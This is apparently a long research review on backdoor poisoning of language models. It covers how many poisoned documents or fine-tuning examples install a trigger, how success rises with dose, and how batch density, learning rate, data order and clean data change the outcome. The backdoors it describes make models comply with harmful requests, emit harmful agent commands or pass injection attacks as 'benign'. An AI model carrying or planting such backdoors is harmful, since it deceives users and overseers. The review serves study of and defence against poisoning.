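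The run at 0.1 per cent ends after about 300 poisoned sequences, so it can be compared only with the very beginning of the run at 5 per cent. The whole experiment covers about 0.6 billion tokens, which is less than the average gap between two poisoned documents in the largest model trained from scratch. It therefore shows that the poisoning rate matters little over short stretches of training, but the 72 models are better evidence about long ones.

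### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. They varied the number of poisoned examples separately from the total number of training examples, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000, and ran each setting five times. The number of poisoned examples largely determined attack success, and increasing the total a hundredfold had little effect. In one fairly typical case, with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, the model complied with 96 per cent of triggered requests. Its clean accuracy was 100 per cent and its near-trigger accuracy was 93 per cent.

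But only the harmless part of the clean data grew. For every poisoned example, the training set contained one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. With 100 poisoned examples there were always 100 refusals, whether there were 800 harmless exchanges or 99,800. The experiment thus shows that harmless chat does not dilute a backdoor much, but it did not test what would happen if refusals, which directly oppose the payload, outnumbered the poisoned examples by a thousand to one.

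An experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that outsiders could fine-tune through a paid service, comes closer to that case. The clean data were English questions with English answers. The poisoned examples came from the same collection, but with the trigger added to the question and the answer translated into German. All of the clean data showed the model how to answer similar questions when the trigger was absent. The attack success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the full set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5 to 9 per cent of the smallest set and 0.05 to 0.09 per cent of the largest. Most settings had only two runs, and most of those with 100,000 examples had one, so the experiment could easily have missed a shift from 60 poisoned examples to 80, but not a hundredfold shift.

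The required number of poisoned examples stayed constant as the amount of clean data changed, but it varied with the learning rate and between models. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it reliably complied with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues could not find out why, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

### Harder payloads

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour takes more poisoned data. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found harmful payloads more difficult to install than gibberish. Two studies from 2026 tested backdoors in agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and using software tools.

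Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (*SilentCall*, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to take an extra, harmful action when the trigger was present. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181, and counted a backdoor as installed if attack success reached 90 per cent. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more often did.

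In the same runs, the poisoning rate predicted success much less well than the absolute number of poisoned documents did. The backdoor took hold in 22 of the 48 runs with a rate between 25 and 35 per cent, but in only 6 of the 17 runs with a rate between 35 and 45 per cent. However, this is a weaker test of dilution than the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, all the runs used one size of model, and runs with more clean data also took more gradient steps.

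Although the number of poisoned examples decided whether a model in this experiment learned the harmful action, the ratio of clean to poisoned examples decided whether the model limited that action to triggered inputs. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor took the harmful action on no more than 2 per cent of untriggered inputs. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did.

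Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put 250 poisoned documents with a harmful command as the payload into pretraining data in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, and the backdoor failed at all three model sizes. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of text or somewhat more, and then turned them into agents through several stages of clean training. They used a generous measure that counts a prompt as a success if even one of 32 sampled answers contains the payload. The table gives the results for one of their two triggers after the last stage of training.

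| Model | Training text | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0% | not run | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | not run | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With the other trigger, 250 poisoned documents gave zero at all three sizes, and 2,500 gave zero at the two sizes where Hu and colleagues tried that many.

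The models were tested after the clean training, so one that never learned the backdoor would look the same as one that learned it and lost it. The result therefore should not be read as a failed replication. Testing earlier would not have settled the question, because even in runs with far more poison, the attack success rate was close to zero right after pretraining and rose only once the model had learned the format in which agents receive their instructions. Judging by the poisoning rates that Hu and colleagues report, their documents were also shorter, averaging about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contain roughly an eighth as much text as the 250 used by Souly and colleagues. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because 2,500 of the shorter documents contain slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250 and still had almost no effect.

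The experiment shows that 250 documents is not a general threshold for every payload, kind of document and stage of testing. It does not show that the required number rises or falls with the size of the corpus. At 50,000 documents, the middle-sized model had by far the strongest backdoor, which fits neither a constant number nor a constant rate. Each figure also comes from a single run, and single runs vary widely in this set-up. In a separate set of runs at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, average success rose with model size, but three 4-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates between 3.8 and 20 per cent.

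### Where the share of the data does matter

Dilution clearly weakens memorisation, another kind of learning from rare text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into pretraining data, repeating each up to 256 times, to see how well models memorised them. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on either 100 or 500 billion tokens. Memorisation depended on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. For example, a password that appeared once in the smaller corpus was easier to extract than the same password in the larger one.

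This experiment resembles the test that Souly and colleagues ran with half and double the text, but it gave the opposite result. One likely reason is that the model must store each part of a long, specific passage from repeated copies of the same words, while a backdoor needs only one association between the trigger and a broad kind of output, which 250 different documents all strengthen. The measures may also exaggerate the contrast. The finished models exceeded the perplexity threshold for gibberish by a factor of four or more, so dilution could have noticeably weakened the backdoor and the attack would still have counted as a success.

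The share of poisoned data also affects a model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much worse models predict clean text when some of their training tokens are corrupted. The relative increase in perplexity approximately follows a power law in the poisoning rate, so doubling the rate multiplies the increase by a roughly fixed factor. This is compatible with backdoors needing a constant number of poisoned documents, because performance on clean text reflects everything the model has read, whereas a backdoor affects inputs that contain a phrase the clean text never uses.

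Even with enough poisoned examples, poisoning can also fail because there is too little clean data. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues with lists of numbers, 5,000 poisoned lists produced no German answers until the researchers added clean lists. Using 100,000 poisoned lists, still without clean ones, gave German in at most 4 per cent of answers. Another of their experiments showed that a minimum number of poisoned examples was needed as well. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on obsolete names of American birds, which led it to answer unrelated questions like someone from the nineteenth century when the trigger was present. With 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, it did so 77 per cent of the time. With only 100 poisoned examples in a training set of the same total size, it did so 8 per cent of the time. The poisoned examples in both experiments did not show the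 payload itself, which may be why clean data mattered so much more than in the work of Souly and colleagues.

### What a constant number implies about the mechanism

The constant number of poisoned documents needed across model sizes is evidence of how quickly clean training undoes their effect. Suppose that each poisoned document moves the model a fixed distance towards the backdoor, and that clean training removes half of the accumulated movement every billion tokens. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned documents are about a billion tokens apart, so their accumulated effect could never exceed that of two documents (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), however many the attacker added at that spacing. In the 600-million-parameter model, where they are 48 million tokens apart, it could reach the effect of about 30. The two models would then behave very differently, but they behaved similarly.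 While poisoned documents keep arriving, clean training must therefore undo their effect much more slowly than this, unless larger models happen to forget more slowly by just the right amount.

Slow forgetting makes sense if the trigger is a phrase that clean text never contains, because few clean examples would then change whatever detects it. This explanation would apply less well to a trigger made of common words, or to one so similar to ordinary text that the detector responds to both.

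It is unclear how far the pattern extends. In every successful run in the study, the poisoned documents were on average at most about a billion tokens apart. Wei and colleagues mention that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, and 250 documents in a corpus of that size would be 60 billion tokens apart on average. Forgetting too slow to notice in the experiments could matter over gaps that long.

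The finding that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant is weak evidence about what training builds, because it is consistent with both the reuse of existing components and a small new pathway. A gibberish payload does little to distinguish the two, since a model can produce random tokens just by making its next-token scores nearly equal, which is a simple change whether or not it uses existing components. The German payload is more useful, because fluent German requires many components that a few hundred examples could hardly build from scratch. However, that argument depends on the number of examples being small, not on it staying constant as the amount of clean data grows.

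Comparing payloads might reveal more, since only the new-pathway account predicts that, among payloads the model can already produce, more complex ones need more examples. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 50 to 90 examples for German, while the experiment by Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 for the extra action. This difference fits the new-pathway account, but the experiments also differed in the model, the trigger, the training settings and the definition of success. The trigger in the Pallakonda experiment was harder to pick out than a rare phrase, so the model may have needed the additional examples to build the detector. Even with the same payload, Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo needed different numbers of examples, so a gap between two experiments need not come from the payload.

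## How success rises around the required number of poisoned examples

In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few and 250 were enough, but no run used a number in between. A backdoor might have a real threshold, below which the model learns nothing useful and above which it learns the whole rule. Or each poisoned example might strengthen the backdoor a little, in which case the "required number" is just the point where its strength passes the cutoff the experimenters chose. Distinguishing these possibilities requires training many models on closely spaced numbers of poisoned examples, which is practical only in fine-tuning.

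### A steep but graded rise

The most detailed measurements come from Lelle, who worked alone and mainly with one small model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and one dataset. Lelle measured attack success as the share of 60 injection attacks that the classifier labelled "benign" when the trigger was added. Success rose gradually between 10 and 25 poisoned examples, although coarser sampling had made the rise look like a jump.

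| Poisoned examples | Models trained | Average attack success | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2% | – |
| 15 | 3 | 31% | 9 points |
| 16 | 3 | 31% | 7 points |
| 17 | 3 | 39% | 8 points |
| 18 | 3 | 46% | 14 points |
| 19 | 3 | 56% | 6 points |
| 20 | 3 | 73% | 17 points |
| 21 | 3 | 79% | 16 points |
| 22 | 3 | 69% | 22 points |
| 23 | 3 | 92% | 2 points |
| 24 | 3 | 94% | 6 points |
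| 25 | 1 | 100% | – |

Between 15 and 24 poisoned examples, each additional example raises success by about seven percentage points on average. The bottom of the curve is less certain, because Lelle trained only one model on 10 examples and none on 11 to 14. The model trained on 10 had a success rate of 1.7 per cent, or one prompt in 60, the same as a model trained on no poisoned examples.

The models differ most in the upper middle of the rise. Lelle attributes this to the choice of examples, arguing that some injection attacks make better poisoned examples than others. But each random seed also set the adapter's starting values and the order of the data, so the experiment can't separate these causes. Any steep curve should also show some extra spread in the middle, because a small difference in the backdoor's strength changes the verdict on many more prompts there than at either end. The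 spreads are rough estimates, since only three models were trained for each number of poisoned examples. The dip at 22 examples is probably noise, since that average has a standard error of about 15 points.

The counts also understate how often the model was trained on poisoned examples. Training ran for 200 steps of 16 examples, or 3,200 draws from a set of roughly 570, so each poisoned example was used five or six times. Twenty-five poisoned examples therefore meant about 140 exposures, and 15 meant about 86. Souly and colleagues made a single pass through the data when they fine-tuned Llama, so 25 poisoned examples would have meant only 25 exposures, and the counts in the two studies are not directly comparable.

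### How steady learning produces a steep curve

Lelle's curve could have this shape without any sudden change in what the model learns. As with the film-review classifier of Zhu and colleagues, the label flips only when the trigger's effect outweighs the prompt's evidence for the other label. That evidence is stronger in some injection attacks than in others, so attack success is the share of prompts in which the trigger outweighs it.

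Suppose every poisoned example adds the same amount to the push. Suppose also that the number of examples needed to flip each prompt follows a bell curve centred on 18, with half the prompts between 15 and 21. Attack success is then 4 per cent with 10 examples, 25 per cent with 15, 67 per cent with 20 and 94 per cent with 25. The predicted rates are within about six percentage points of Lelle's averages at every number Lelle tested from 10 to 25, except 22. Under these assumptions, the backdoor's strength grows by the same amount with each example, and success rises steeply only because most of the prompts flip within a narrow range.

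The good match doesn't prove the push grows linearly, because a different growth pattern combined with a different spread of prompts could fit equally well. Measuring the log-odds of "benign" on triggered prompts at each number of poisoned examples would test this more directly.

Some evidence suggests that poisoned examples change a model even when there are too few of them for the trigger to have a visible effect. Lelle measured how unevenly the size of the weight changes was distributed across the adapter's 196 matrices. For four clean adapters, this statistic was at most 1.052 (in units of 0.0001). Adapters trained on 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, although their attack success was no higher than a clean adapter's. But each of these three scores comes from a single adapter, and the statistic did not separate clean from poisoned adapters in a larger model,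 where the random seed affected it more than the poison did. The statistic also measures only changes in the weights, so a higher value need not mean that a trigger detector has started to form.

Lelle's finished backdoor also responded to RFC citations other than the trained trigger, and this wider response seemed to develop late. With 15 poisoned examples, the trained trigger worked on 25 per cent of prompts and other RFC citations on 16 per cent. The figures were 53 and 26 per cent with 20 examples, and 100 and 92 per cent with 25. Lelle suggests that the model first comes close to memorising the exact phrase and later reorganises around the token "RFC", but the same threshold effect complicates this claim.

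A constant difference in strength would produce much the same pattern. In the bell-curve example, suppose that other RFC citations are always five-sixths as strong as the trained one. When the trained trigger succeeds on 25 per cent of prompts, the others succeed on 11 per cent, and when it succeeds on 53 per cent, they succeed on 27 per cent. Once the trained trigger is much stronger than most prompts require, the others succeed nearly as often. The detector could therefore have been equally general at every dose, even though its breadth became visible only when it was strong enough.

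### What shifts the curve

Changing the model, the adapter or the trigger moves the curve considerably. The table shows attack success with 25 poisoned examples in each of Lelle's variations.

| Variation | Models trained | Average attack success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 1 | 100% | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 3 | 53% | 52–55% |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16, a longer trigger of mostly common words | 3 | 79% | 67–90% |
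| Llama 3.2 1B, rank 16 | 3 | 71% | about 30% to over 90% |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 1 | 100% | – |

The larger Qwen model needed far fewer examples, reaching 50 per cent average success at about 6, compared with about 18 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its average success was 6 per cent with 3 poisoned examples, 26 per cent with 5, 66 per cent with 7, 85 per cent with 10 and 96 per cent with 15. Lelle's starker comparison, 58 per cent success at 5 examples in the larger model against zero in the smaller, uses the best of three larger models and a single smaller one. The other two larger models reached only 3 and 15 per cent.

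Lelle concludes that greater capacity reduces the amount of poisoned data needed, but the larger model differs in several ways. Its matrices are wider, so an adapter of the same rank has more trainable parameters, and it may already represent the trigger phrase more distinctly. Whatever the cause, with the clean data fixed, the larger model needed only about a third as many poisoned examples as the smaller one. This reduction could have offset some dilution in the pretraining runs.

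The effect of adapter rank also has two possible explanations. Lelle attributes the weak backdoor at rank 8 to a shortage of capacity that affects the backdoor but not the main task, since clean accuracy was about 95 to 97 per cent at every rank. But a rank-8 adapter for this model has millions of trainable parameters, and higher-rank adapters also made larger changes to the weights in the same 200 steps. The rank-8 adapters may therefore have been at an earlier stage of learning the backdoor, roughly where a rank-16 adapter gets with 18 or 19 poisoned examples. Training them for longer would help to decide between the explanations, because a rise to 100 per cent success would rule out a shortage of capacity.

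The learning rate has a similar effect. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, using 1,000 training examples in total, raising the learning-rate setting 16-fold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for more than 80 per cent success from 90 to 20. Larger steps add no information about the trigger, so the required number depends at least partly on how far training moves the weights, not only on how much evidence the model needs to identify the rule.

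### A formula for the curve

Souly and colleagues also looked for a formula that links attack success to the number of poisoned examples, b, and the total number of training examples, n. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries combinations of simple operations such as multiplication, powers and logarithms and keeps those that fit the data. For the Llama model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, they obtained:

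ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

With no poisoned examples, 0.86^b equals 1 and success is 0.86/n, which is practically zero. Each poisoned example reduces 0.86^b by 14 per cent. As 0.86^b approaches zero, n^(0.86^b) approaches 1 and success approaches its ceiling of 86 per cent.

To find the number of poisoned examples, b, needed for half success, set ASR to 0.5. Then n^(0.86^b) must equal 0.86/0.5, or 1.72. Taking logarithms gives 0.86^b = ln 1.72 / ln n, and taking them again gives b = ln(ln 1.72 / ln n) / ln 0.86. This is about 17 for n = 1,000 and about 20 for n = 100,000, so a dataset a hundred times larger needs only about three more poisoned examples. The increase is small because b depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of n, and even squaring the size of the dataset adds fewer than five examples.

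| Poisoned examples | Success by the formula, n = 1,000 | Success by the formula, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 15 | 42% | 26% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

The S-shape is easier to understand if we rearrange the formula as −ln(ASR/0.86) = 0.86^b × ln n. The left-hand side measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far success falls short of its ceiling, and each example cuts this shortfall by 14 per cent. With n = 1,000, the first five examples reduce it from 6.9 to 3.2, but success is still only 3 per cent. Success rises fastest at about 13 examples, where each one adds nearly five percentage points, and levels off once little of the shortfall remains.

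If attack success were the probability of a single payload token, its negative logarithm would be the loss on that token. The formula would then describe a loss whose gap above a floor shrinks by the same proportion with each poisoned example. This smooth learning produces an S-curve even without greedy decoding, as do steadily rising log-odds. This is only an analogy, because compliance with a harmful request is judged on the whole answer.

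There are good reasons not to treat the formula as a law. Souly and colleagues warn that many functions behave similarly over the range they studied, and that small changes to the data or the permitted operations can produce a different equation. Because they searched for the simplest formula that contained success, b and n, the presence of n is weak evidence that dataset size has any effect. One of their models also exceeded the 86 per cent ceiling, complying with 96 per cent of triggered requests.

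The printed formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^b), fits the reported results poorly. It gives 80 per cent success at about 32 poisoned examples for n = 1,000 and 37 for n = 100,000, but in the experiments success passed 80 per cent only between 50 and 90. Rounding may explain the gap, since 0.94 rounds to 0.9 and would give about 54 and 63. The Llama formula is less sensitive to rounding, because rounding 0.86 to two digits shifts its halfway point by less than one example.

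The Pythia formula has a different problem, which is that the stated definition of b does not fit the results. The formula is ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^b), which does not contain n and gives success rates of 14, 48, 76 and 90 per cent for b from 1 to 4. Souly and colleagues define b as the number of poisoned samples, but four poisoned sequences could hardly have installed the German backdoor. The rates match the experiment with fully poisoned batches, where about four batches were enough. So b must count batches of 1,024 sequences here, and its values can't be compared with those in the fine-tuning formulas.

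### Coarser sweeps

*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) reports a "sharp threshold" at a few tens of poisoned examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5-turbo, on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 5 to 250 were poisoned. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request and the trigger with the single word "Sure". Beyond about 50 poisoned examples, the models answered "Sure" almost every time the trigger was present, and the rate of harmful answers levelled off, largely regardless of the size of the model or dataset.

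This is compatible with a gradual rise. Under the Llama formula with n = 1,000, success rises smoothly from 3 per cent at 5 poisoned examples to 86 per cent at 50. On a horizontal axis that extends to 250, this rise looks abrupt because it takes up less than a fifth of the width.

The experiment's training data contained no harmful answers, yet the Llama models often output "Sure" and then complied with the request. They must have drawn the harmful content from abilities they already had, which fits the reuse account. GPT-3.5-turbo also learned from the poisoned data to output "Sure" after the trigger, but it tended to stop there instead of complying. A curve for the word "Sure" therefore measures a different part of the route from trigger to payload than a curve for harmful answers.

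Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, varied the poisoning rate in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a backdoor meant to produce toxic text. The backdoor mostly failed at a rate of 1 per cent. It worked in Llama and Mistral by 2 per cent, and Qwen and OLMo had also shifted more clearly towards a working backdoor by 5 per cent. At 50 per cent, in runs with 1,000 training examples, the success rate was at least 99.7 per cent in all four models.

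If the sweep used 1,000 examples, rates of 1, 2 and 5 per cent correspond to 10, 20 and 50 poisoned examples, close to the range where the Llama formula rises. But Bao and colleagues give that size only for the runs at 50 per cent, and many of their other experiments used 100 examples, which would make the counts 1, 2 and 5. The number of exposures to poisoned examples is less ambiguous because it depends only on the rate, the batch size and the number of steps. The 50 per cent runs lasted 200 steps. If the sweep did too, and used the study's standard batch size of 16, the three rates give about 32, 64 and 160 exposures. This roughly agrees with Lelle's backdoor, which went from failure to full success between about 58 and 140 exposures, though the payloads and adapters differ. When training repeats its data, exposures may be a better unit for comparing studies than rates or counts of distinct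 examples.

Bao and colleagues also looked for traces of fine-tuning in the weights. They scored each model by how closely its weight changes resembled those of reference models trained only on harmful answers, as opposed to refusals or ordinary tasks. For harmful fine-tuning without a trigger, the score rose continuously across 19 shares of harmful data, with no sign of a threshold. For backdoors, they added backdoored reference models, and the results were much less clear. The score ranked a backdoored model above a clean one 62.5 per cent of the time at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, 75 per cent at 5 per cent and 69 per cent at 50 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Attack success rose from very low to almost total over the same range, so the score did not track the strength of the backdoor.

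In the experiments without a trigger, the share of harmful examples predicted the score better than their number did. This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that number matters more than share for backdoors. The score is itself a ratio, so it should respond to the mixture of data. Every run in the comparison also lasted 100 steps, whether the dataset had 50 examples or 200. At a share of 10 per cent, the model therefore saw harmful examples about 160 times in either case, although the smaller dataset had 5 different ones and the larger had 20.

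## Experiments that change the order, density and contrast of the training data

Two training runs with the same poisoned examples can produce backdoors of very different strength, depending on how many poisoned examples share a batch, how large the weight update is after each batch, when the poisoned examples appear in training, and what the clean examples look like. Experimenters can vary each of these factors without changing the poisoned examples.

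### Poisoned examples that share a batch

Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point for 100 steps. They varied the density and the frequency of the poison separately. Poisoned sequences made up 10, 25 or 50 per cent of each poisoned batch (about 100, 256 or 512 of 1,024 sequences), and poisoned batches came every step, every second step or every fifth step.

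At a given density of poisoned sequences per batch, the model needed the same number of them before it reliably switched to German, whatever the frequency. At higher densities, it needed more poisoned sequences but only slightly fewer gradient steps, so most of the extra sequences were wasted.

Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of "sequential gradient steps" on poisoned data. These steps need not be consecutive, since the poisoning was no less effective with gaps of four clean batches. It seems to matter that the model changes between one poisoned batch and the next. The training program calculates the gradients for a whole batch from the same parameter values, so the five-hundredth poisoned sequence in that batch mostly repeats the correction that the first hundred already supplied. A new example can correct what is still wrong only after the step has updated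 the parameters.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, may add to the effect. Language models are usually trained with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which divide each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. If the poison makes a gradient five times as large at every step, the steps therefore don't grow by the same factor.

However, the number of separate steps cannot be all that matters. When Souly and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate from 5 to 0.1 per cent, the model saw about 300 poisoned sequences over 300 steps instead of six, and the backdoor worked about as well. If only steps counted, the thinly spread poison should have worked far better. Both results would fit if each extra poisoned sequence in a batch added less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that a batch with k poisoned sequences pushes the model k/(k + 100) units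 towards the backdoor, and that the backdoor works after a total push of 2.

| Poisoned sequences per batch | Poisoned batches needed | Poisoned sequences needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 | 202 |
| 51 (5 per cent) | about 6 | about 300 |
| 102 (10 per cent) | about 4 | about 400 |
| 512 (50 per cent) | about 2.4 | about 1,220 |

The number of poisoned sequences needed rises by only half as their density goes from 1 to 51 per batch, an increase that noisy data could easily hide. It triples between 102 and 512 per batch. An attacker who scatters a few hundred documents through a pretraining corpus stays at the low densities near the top of the table, where the number of examples predicts fairly well whether the attack will work. Souly and colleagues also expect density to matter little in realistic attacks.

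Experiments with batch size have given conflicting results. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, fine-tuned models that write short descriptions of computer code. With a poisoning rate of 0.05 per cent, the trigger worked more than 30 per cent of the time in CodeT5 when each batch held a single example, and never with larger batches. A poisoned example in a batch of one supplies the whole gradient for that step, whereas clean examples outweigh it in a larger batch. But smaller batches also mean more steps per pass through the data, so the trigger may have worked simply because the model's weights changed more.

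Clarke and colleagues found the opposite in their experiment with lists of numbers, where the payload was answering in German. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, with three runs at each of five batch sizes. No run with batches of 16, 32 or 64 produced any German answers, although those runs took the most steps. One of the three runs at 128 reached 30 per cent German answers, and two at 256 reached 24 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model needs about one poisoned example per batch. This can't be a strict rule, because 1,500 poisoned lists among 400,000 clean ones still produced 42 to 62 per cent German answers, with an average of 0.48 poisoned lists per batch.

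The difference may come from the kind of poison. Wang and colleagues put the payload in the poisoned examples, so one example is enough to push the model strongly toward it. A list of numbers carries at most a faint trace of German, which might be lost in the noise of a single training step. When poisoned and clean lists share a batch, their gradients partly cancel wherever the lists are alike, and the remaining gradient is more likely to reflect how they differ. Nobody has tested this explanation, and very few runs succeeded at the larger batch sizes.

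### Larger steps do not replace examples one for one

If a backdoor required the weights to move a fixed distance, doubling the learning rate would halve the number of poisoned examples needed. The experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo are a good test of this because Souly and colleagues used a batch size of 1 and a single pass through the data, so each poisoned example had exactly one gradient step to itself.

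Raising the learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 reduced the number of poisoned examples the model needed from 90 to 20, a 4.5-fold reduction. If the weights had to move a fixed distance to form the backdoor, about 6 examples would have been enough at the higher setting. Souly and colleagues tested counts in steps of ten, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about fourfold to ninefold, still well short of sixteenfold.

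Based on only these two endpoints, the number falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the learning rate. Several things could make large steps less efficient. A gradient is accurate only near the current parameter values, so a step 16 times as long can overshoot or go in a somewhat wrong direction. Steps on clean examples are also 16 times as long and may disturb a half-formed backdoor more. The density experiment suggests that the model may also need a minimum number of chances to correct itself. Lower learning rates also required more poisoned examples in Llama, with training sets of 10,000, so the relation isn't peculiar to OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

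### Poison at the start or at the end

Souly and colleagues also tried three orderings of the Llama training data, with the poisoned examples shuffled throughout, all at the start, or all at the end. Each poisoned example kept its matching refusal, so in the last two orderings one block mixed poisoned examples with refusals and the other contained harmless chat.

Shuffled poison worked best. Souly and colleagues report that 20 poisoned examples were enough at the start of training but not at the end, yet they also report that poison at the start was "mostly ineffective". These statements can both be true if they describe different doses. At 20 examples, poison at the start left a backdoor that partly survived the clean training after it, while poison at the end achieved little. At 100 or more, poison at the end worked about as well as shuffled poison and better than poison at the start, which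 stayed weak over most of the range because the long stretch of clean training wore the backdoor down.

It is surprising that 20 poisoned examples failed at the end of training, since no clean data followed to undo them. The only difference from placing them at the start is that the harmless training came first. Souly and colleagues conclude that this training must make the backdoor harder to install, even though it does not fully remove one already there. In support, they found that fewer poisoned examples were enough at the end of a 1,000-example run than at the end of a 10,000-example run. They say they have no good explanation, and suggest only that harmless fine-tuning somehow moves the weights to where the backdoor is harder to learn.

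The number of gradient steps may partly explain why shuffled poison works better than poison in a block at the start or end. Twenty poisoned examples and 20 refusals fill little more than one batch of 32, so a block of them produces about two gradient steps. When they are shuffled through 10,000 examples, the 20 poisoned examples land in nearly 20 separate batches. This doesn't explain why a block at the start works better than one at the end, since both produce the same number of steps.

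Momentum could account for some of that remaining difference. Adam and similar optimisers update the model using a running average of recent gradients, so with the usual settings a new gradient has about a tenth of its effect immediately and the rest over the following steps. If the Llama runs used such an optimiser, as most fine-tuning does, training ended before the 20 poisoned examples in the last two steps could have most of their effect. Poisoned examples in the first two steps had time to take full effect, and no earlier gradients diluted them. But the average covers only about ten steps, and even the 1,000-example run had about 30, so momentum doesn't explain why 10,000 examples hindered the backdoor more than 1,000 did.

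The Pythia experiment with three checkpoints showed no such hardening. The backdoor formed as fast after 142,000 batches as after 35,000. However, that experiment used more than a thousand poisoned sequences per step, and in Llama the difference appeared only at very small doses.

The learning-rate schedule also changes the effect of data order. When Souly and colleagues steadily lowered the rate during fine-tuning, shuffled poison worked as before, but poison placed at the end largely failed because the steps were tiny by then. An apparent order effect can therefore be caused by the learning rate, so experiments on order should hold the rate constant.

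Chance differences in order may also contribute to the variation between seeds. In the agent experiment by Pallakonda and colleagues, four runs with the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples ended with attack success ranging from 23 to 99.7 per cent. Their final training losses differed by no more than 0.007, so the loss did not indicate which backdoors worked. The seed may have changed other things besides the order, such as the adapter's starting values.

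### When a backdoor needs clean data

Adding clean data can determine whether a backdoor forms. In one case, adding 100,000 clean lists of numbers raised the rate of German answers from zero to 72 per cent. Clarke and colleagues call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

The poison works through subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. A copy of the model that was instructed to answer in German wrote the poisoned lists, but Clarke and colleagues kept only lists of integers, so no German word remained. The same model wrote the clean lists without the instruction, for users with a name other than the trigger or no name. The researchers tested each fine-tuned model on ten ordinary requests, such as "Tell me a short story." The model trained on the mixture usually replied in German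 when the user had the trigger name, and never when the user had another name or none.

The extra training steps do not explain the result, since the poisoned lists alone still gave zero after just as many. Repetition isn't the cause either. One pass over 50,000 different poisoned lists and a million clean ones gave 84 per cent, close to the 72 and 77 per cent from ten passes over a tenth as much data. (Clarke and colleagues matched the number of steps only at the two ends of the curve, so the extra steps could still affect its shape in between.)

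They also held the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The share of German answers rose from zero with no poison to 59 per cent with 30 per cent poison, then fell to zero when every list was poisoned. A second set of runs showed the same rise and fall, but the peak was lower and came at 35 per cent poison, so its height and position are uncertain.

The effect is not confined to German or to subliminal learning.

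| Poisoned data | Payload | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 lists of numbers | Answers in German | 0% | 72% |
| 600 obsolete bird names | Answers like someone from the nineteenth century | 8% | 72% |
| Answers that exploit a scoring rule | Harmful answers to unrelated questions | 7% | 16% |
| 500 mislabelled digits | Labels other digits "7" | 10% | 61% |

The bird-name figures come from the 8-billion-parameter model with 20,000 clean examples. They probably overstate how often the payload appeared, because the language model that judged the answers applied a loose standard. A person checked 220 of a smaller model's answers that the judge had counted as nineteenth-century and found a coherent persona in only 56 per cent. The rest mostly contained stray archaic fragments, but these too appeared only with the trigger.

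In the third row, the trigger was a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) with a request to satisfy the scoring rule. Each training set had 970 examples, and every run took the same number of steps. Replacing four-fifths of the poisoned examples with clean ones more than doubled the rate of harmful answers. This effect is much smaller than the others, and the untrained model already gave harmful answers 4 per cent of the time.

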